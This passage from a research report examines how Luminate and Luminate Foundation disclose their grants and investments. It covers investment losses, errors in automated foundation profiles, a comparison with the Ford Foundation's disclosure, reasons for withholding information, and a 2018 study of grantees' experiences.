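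Luminate Foundation appears to have recovered nothing from CcHUB. The total sale proceeds on its 2022 return match what it received for the trust's shares. The return subtracts a small gain on those shares from the CcHUB loss and reports a net loss of $526,806, so only the accounts show the full loss.

By the end of 2022 the foundation had therefore lost about $3 million of the $4 million it had invested. Programme-related investments often carry risks that a commercial investor would avoid, so the loss alone does not mean the investments were a mistake. The $1 million in private notes was still on the books at its original value at the end of 2023. The accounts do not name the borrower.

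The foundation spent $4 million on investments, equal to about 2% of its grant payments from 2020 to 2024. The proportion could be quite different for Luminate as a whole, because its other entities may hold most of the companies in the database.

### Errors in automated profiles

Many websites automatically generate profiles of US foundations from tax data, and several of their profiles of Luminate Foundation contain errors. Granted AI's profile mixes up the foundation with Luminate in Rochester, New York, an accelerator that invests in optics start-ups. It attributes the fall in the foundation's assets to investments in those companies and advises applicants to prepare an investor pitch. The same page lists the foundation's actual grants to Liberty, Conectas and other campaign groups.

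Other errors are harder to spot:

- Granted AI puts the 2022 payments at $68.6 million across 306 grants. Both numbers are double the correct ones, so its cumulative total of $135.9 million is also about $34 million too high.
- Intellispect's *Luminate Foundation Inc* puts the 2022 grants at $54,572,988. This is the $34,322,931 that the foundation paid plus the $20,250,057 it still owed, so adding up such figures over several years would count many grants twice.
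- Kindora dates the 2024 grants to 2025 and the 2023 grants to 2024.
- Cause IQ's *Luminate Foundation* reports a single grant in the latest year, though the foundation has paid at least 91 in every year since 2020.

A safer way to catch these mistakes is to compare a profile's yearly total with the line for grants paid on the first page of the tax return. Checking the foundation's tax number, 82-3941326, is not enough, because Granted AI attaches the correct number to the wrong organisation.

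## How Luminate's disclosure compares with that of other funders

Luminate publishes some of its records because the law requires it and others by choice. Every private foundation in the United States files the same kind of tax return, so funders differ mainly in what else they publish.

### What US law requires

A private foundation must list each grant on Form 990-PF with the recipient's name and address, the purpose and the amount, and must also list grants approved for later years. The return covers the foundation's assets, directors and donors. Anyone may read it, and the first page of the Ford Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2020 is marked "Open to Public Inspection". A foundation must make its three latest returns available, but Ford, a large American funder of social justice work, keeps every return since 2011 on its website, according to the Ford Foundation's *Grants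 database FAQs*.

The law does not require funders to report a grant's start date, the region where the work takes place or the reasons for choosing the recipient. The stated purpose can be very short. The *Grants data fact sheet* from Candid, a US non-profit that collects data on grants, warns that grant records taken from tax filings tend to have little descriptive text, while funders that report directly often supply more.

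Tax data is also slow, because a return can take six months to two years to reach Candid after the foundation files it. A foundation that uses the full extension files its 2025 return in November 2026, so a grant it paid in January 2025 might not appear in Candid's data until sometime between May 2027 and November 2028.

None of these duties apply to a limited liability company (LLC). A foundation has to disclose its grants because it is exempt from most taxes, and an ordinary LLC is not. An LLC's profits and losses usually go on its owners' tax returns, which are confidential. If Luminate Holdings LLC paid a campaign group directly, the payment would not appear on Luminate Foundation's return, and it would appear in Luminate's database only if Luminate chose to add it. The campaign group would not have to name the donor publicly either, since the public copies of US charities' returns leave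 out donors' names. Money that the LLC gave to the foundation would become visible once the foundation paid it out.

Luminate's database is most useful as a record of money that the foundation did not pay. It includes project agreements that probably come from other entities, and it names companies Luminate has invested in, such as the Nigerian media company Big Cabal Media. Luminate does not have to publish any of this, and the database may be the only public record of some of these deals.

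### Twelve tests of disclosure

Seven of the tests apply to a single entry in a funder's database, which should name the recipient and give the amount, the date and length, the purpose, the region and the reasons for the grant. The entry should also give the amount when the recipient is a company. The other five apply to the funder's records as a whole: whether readers can download them in bulk, whether an open licence allows reuse, how recent the newest record is, and whether the funder publishes audited accounts and a yearly narrative report.

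| Test | Luminate | Ford Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | Total committed | Total approved |
| Date and length | Year; length only in some descriptions | Month of approval, start and end |
| Purpose | Yes, but quality varies | Yes |
| Region | Yes | Funding office only |
| Reasons for the grant | Rarely | Not in the entries checked |
| Amounts for companies | Withheld | Not checked |
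| Bulk download | Apparently, in return for an email address | Not checked |
| Open licence | Only for the IATI file | Not checked |
| Newest record | Database version of 10 September 2025 | Grant approved in October 2025 |
| Audited accounts | For some entities | Not checked |
| Yearly narrative report | Only for one small British charity | Annual reports for 1950–2012 |

The clearest difference is that the Ford Foundation dates its grants more precisely than Luminate does. In March 2025 Ford approved $400,000 for Check My Ads Institute, which campaigns against harmful content in digital advertising, and the entry shows that the grant runs from May 2025 to April 2027. Ford gives the same details for a $450,000 grant to New Venture Fund, approved in October 2025. Luminate lists its 27-month grant to ARTICLE 19 only under the year 2024, with no starting month.

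Luminate evidently has these dates, since it supplied them for the Transparency Initiative's shared table, which readers could also download in Excel or CSV format. Some grantees also publish them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Grants & Donors* (2026) lists a $232,500 grant from Luminate for work on illicit financial flows, running from December 2021 to November 2024. Adding start and end dates to the database would let readers spread each commitment over the right years and compare it much more easily with the tax returns.

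Luminate's database identifies the regions its grants support more clearly than the Ford Foundation's does, because it has a geographic focus field. DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Ford Foundation in 2024-2025*, an analysis of Ford's database as of 9 April 2026, had to use the office that handled each grant as a proxy for its region. The US office handled 2,618 grants, or 70% of the total, followed by South America with 403 and Africa with 400. But the US office can fund work abroad, so these numbers may overstate how much of Ford's funding stays in the United States.

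Luminate's database may also be better for older grants, because it keeps many entries for organisations Luminate no longer funds. Ford's is meant to show only active grants, which appear after the first payment and remain until the recipient has met all its reporting requirements. Ford's entries include a note about how it labels grants from 2006 to 2018, so in practice it may keep some for longer.

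Luminate was still updating the database regularly in 2025. Copies in English and Spanish have five different update dates between September 2024 and September 2025, the latest being 10 September 2025. Luminate may have updated it again since then.

The open-data file is much older. IATI dates the file's last data update to 30 June 2022, and its dashboard still showed the same 271 activities in July 2026. Luminate had promised an update every six months, so it had missed about eight. The file cannot include any of the $51 million that Luminate Foundation paid in 2023 and 2024. It has an open licence, but anyone who used it to study Luminate's current funding would be badly misled.

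Luminate does not appear to publish an annual report on the whole group. The closest equivalent is Luminate Strategic Initiatives' *Report of the Trustees* (2024), which British law requires. It covers only that small charity and describes its first year as an initial search for partners to fund. Luminate's *2022-2027 Strategy* sets out four outcomes for the five years and explains that Luminate runs its own projects as well as funding other people's, but a strategy does not show what Luminate spent or whether the work succeeded. Ford may have a similar gap, since its FAQ offers annual reports only up to 2012 and tax returns after that.

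There is too little evidence on four other funders of technology policy to include them in the table. The MacArthur Foundation's entry for Trinity College Dublin gives the amount and the four-year term, so it passes at least the tests for recipient, amount and length. MacArthur also announces new funding promptly. Its *More than $18 Million to Advance Global Journalism and Defend Press Freedom* came out on 4 December 2026.

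Omidyar Network, like Luminate, combines charitable grants with for-profit investments, according to the Associated Press. It must therefore also decide whether to publish the amounts it invests in companies. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes a pooled fund that gave $8 million to its first grantees and committed another $10 million to an open call. A funder's own database may list only its contribution to such a fund, as Luminate's does for the European AI & Society Fund. The evidence here is not enough to rank Open Society Foundations or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) against Luminate on disclosure.

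### Reasons to withhold information

Publishing a grant can put the recipient in danger. Governments that want to silence critics often portray them as agents of foreign donors. Russia has had a "foreign agents" law since 2012, and Georgia passed a similar one in 2024. A public list of grants makes it easier for officials to find groups that receive foreign money, and a detailed description may reveal what a group is planning.

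Luminate gives security as a reason for removing or anonymising grants in its IATI file. But its database names many groups that challenge governments, including SERAP, which goes to court to protect dissent in Nigeria, and Spaces for Change, which tracked threats to civic freedom around the country's 2023 elections. Luminate may have left out other groups that face greater danger. But security is a poor explanation for the gaps in the entries it does publish, because adding a start month to an entry that already names the group and the amount would hardly increase the risk.

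The foundation's tax return names its grantees anyway, so Luminate could keep a grantee's name out of the public record only by paying through an entity that does not publish its grants or through an intermediary that passes the money on.

Some grantees benefit from publicity. Simply Secure's *On Trust & Transparency* (2019) quotes one participant who said the Omidyar name had protected the organisation during difficult times. Many others worried that money from a "Silicon Valley" funder could count against them, especially if their work criticised free markets or large technology companies. The recipient is probably the best judge of whether publicity will help. IDFI, the Georgian transparency group, published its whole 2022 grant agreement with Luminate online, including the payment and reporting terms.

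Commercial confidentiality is a better explanation for the missing investment amounts. The size of an investment, together with the share of the company it bought, shows what the investor thought the company was worth. Later investors could use that figure to bargain for a lower price. Luminate's stake in Big Cabal Media was seed equity, an early investment, and the company may need to raise more money, so there is an ordinary business reason to keep the amount private.

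The reason for confidentiality weakens with time. The Correspondent has closed and no longer has a bargaining position to protect, but Luminate still withholds the figure in the amount field. Besides the 2018 loan, the description mentions a "refinancing" to cover operating costs, but seems to give no amount for the refinancing. Confidentiality also doesn't explain why Luminate publishes no yearly total for its investments, since a total for a year with several deals would not reveal the terms of any one of them.

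The missing grant dates, the out-of-date IATI file and the lack of a group report probably have more to do with staff time and priorities than with security or confidentiality.

### What grantees found unclear

The best evidence of how grantees experienced the funding process comes from a study that Luminate commissioned in June 2018 from Simply Secure, a non-profit that specialises in privacy and design. Simply Secure conducted 20 interviews, 17 with current grantees and three with other people, such as experts in the field. It also surveyed 122 organisations, of which 53 replied. It had already interviewed 14 of those 53, so about 56 grantees took part in all.

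To make criticism safe, the researchers used aliases, took notes by hand and stored participants' data on encrypted devices. Luminate helped design the research but could not see who had said what, according to Simply Secure.

The sample did not include former grantees, who might have been the most critical. Few for-profit companies responded, so Simply Secure removed them from the counts, but some of the anonymous quotations may come from them. Organisations with very good or very bad relationships may also have been less likely to take part.

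The most common complaint was about the funding process, which more than two thirds of interviewees found long, difficult and opaque. Some described applications that took over a year, with requests to send the same information to several people. Others did not understand the role of the investment committee, which approves grants, and were unsure how much of what they told their main contact would reach it. Almost all the grantees thought their own case was exceptional, so they could not explain how the funder made decisions in general.

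Grantees were also unsure what staff wanted from them. Staff sometimes campaigned on the same issues as the groups they funded, and grantees could not always tell whether a comment was a personal opinion or a sign of future funding. Offers of extra help caused similar confusion. In the survey, 88% of respondents said help with fundraising would be extremely desirable, but some participants feared that accepting support would make them look weak. More than a third of respondents saw no benefit in having the funder's staff on their boards, though organisations that had such a board member were more positive.

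Many of these problems affected some grantees more than others. Those who objected to a proposed target or reporting format often got it changed, and they were the most satisfied. Others assumed they had to accept whatever the funder proposed. Simply Secure therefore recommended clearer explanations of each step and a consistent process that would give every organisation the same chance to negotiate.

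In his foreword, King listed changes that Luminate had already made. In October 2018 it launched a new website that explained its investment process. It published its strategic plan for the first time in January 2019 and opened the grants database that June. It also set up a team to support grantees and hired a director of learning and impact. Some of this work was under way during the research, so the study did not necessarily cause the changes.

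The database did little to address the main complaint, because it rarely gives the reasons for a grant. The website's guide to the process was more relevant to that complaint, but the study ended too early to show whether grantees found it helpful.

Luminate does seem to have followed one recommendation, to give grantees time to adjust before their funding ended. In the 13 May 2025 version of the database, Luminate describes several grants as final, including one-year grants to Afrobarometer, an African survey organisation, and Connected Development, a Nigerian group. IDFI's 2022 agreement was also an exit grant. However, Luminate may have made such grants before the study, and a final grant helps a recipient plan only if it knows early enough that the grant will be the last.

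Simply Secure finished its interviews and survey in September 2018, a month before Luminate launched, so participants were describing the team's work at Omidyar Network. Both Simply Secure and King presented the results as a baseline for judging Luminate later. The team had also taken part in surveys in 2014 and 2017. It is unclear whether Luminate has surveyed its grantees since 2018.
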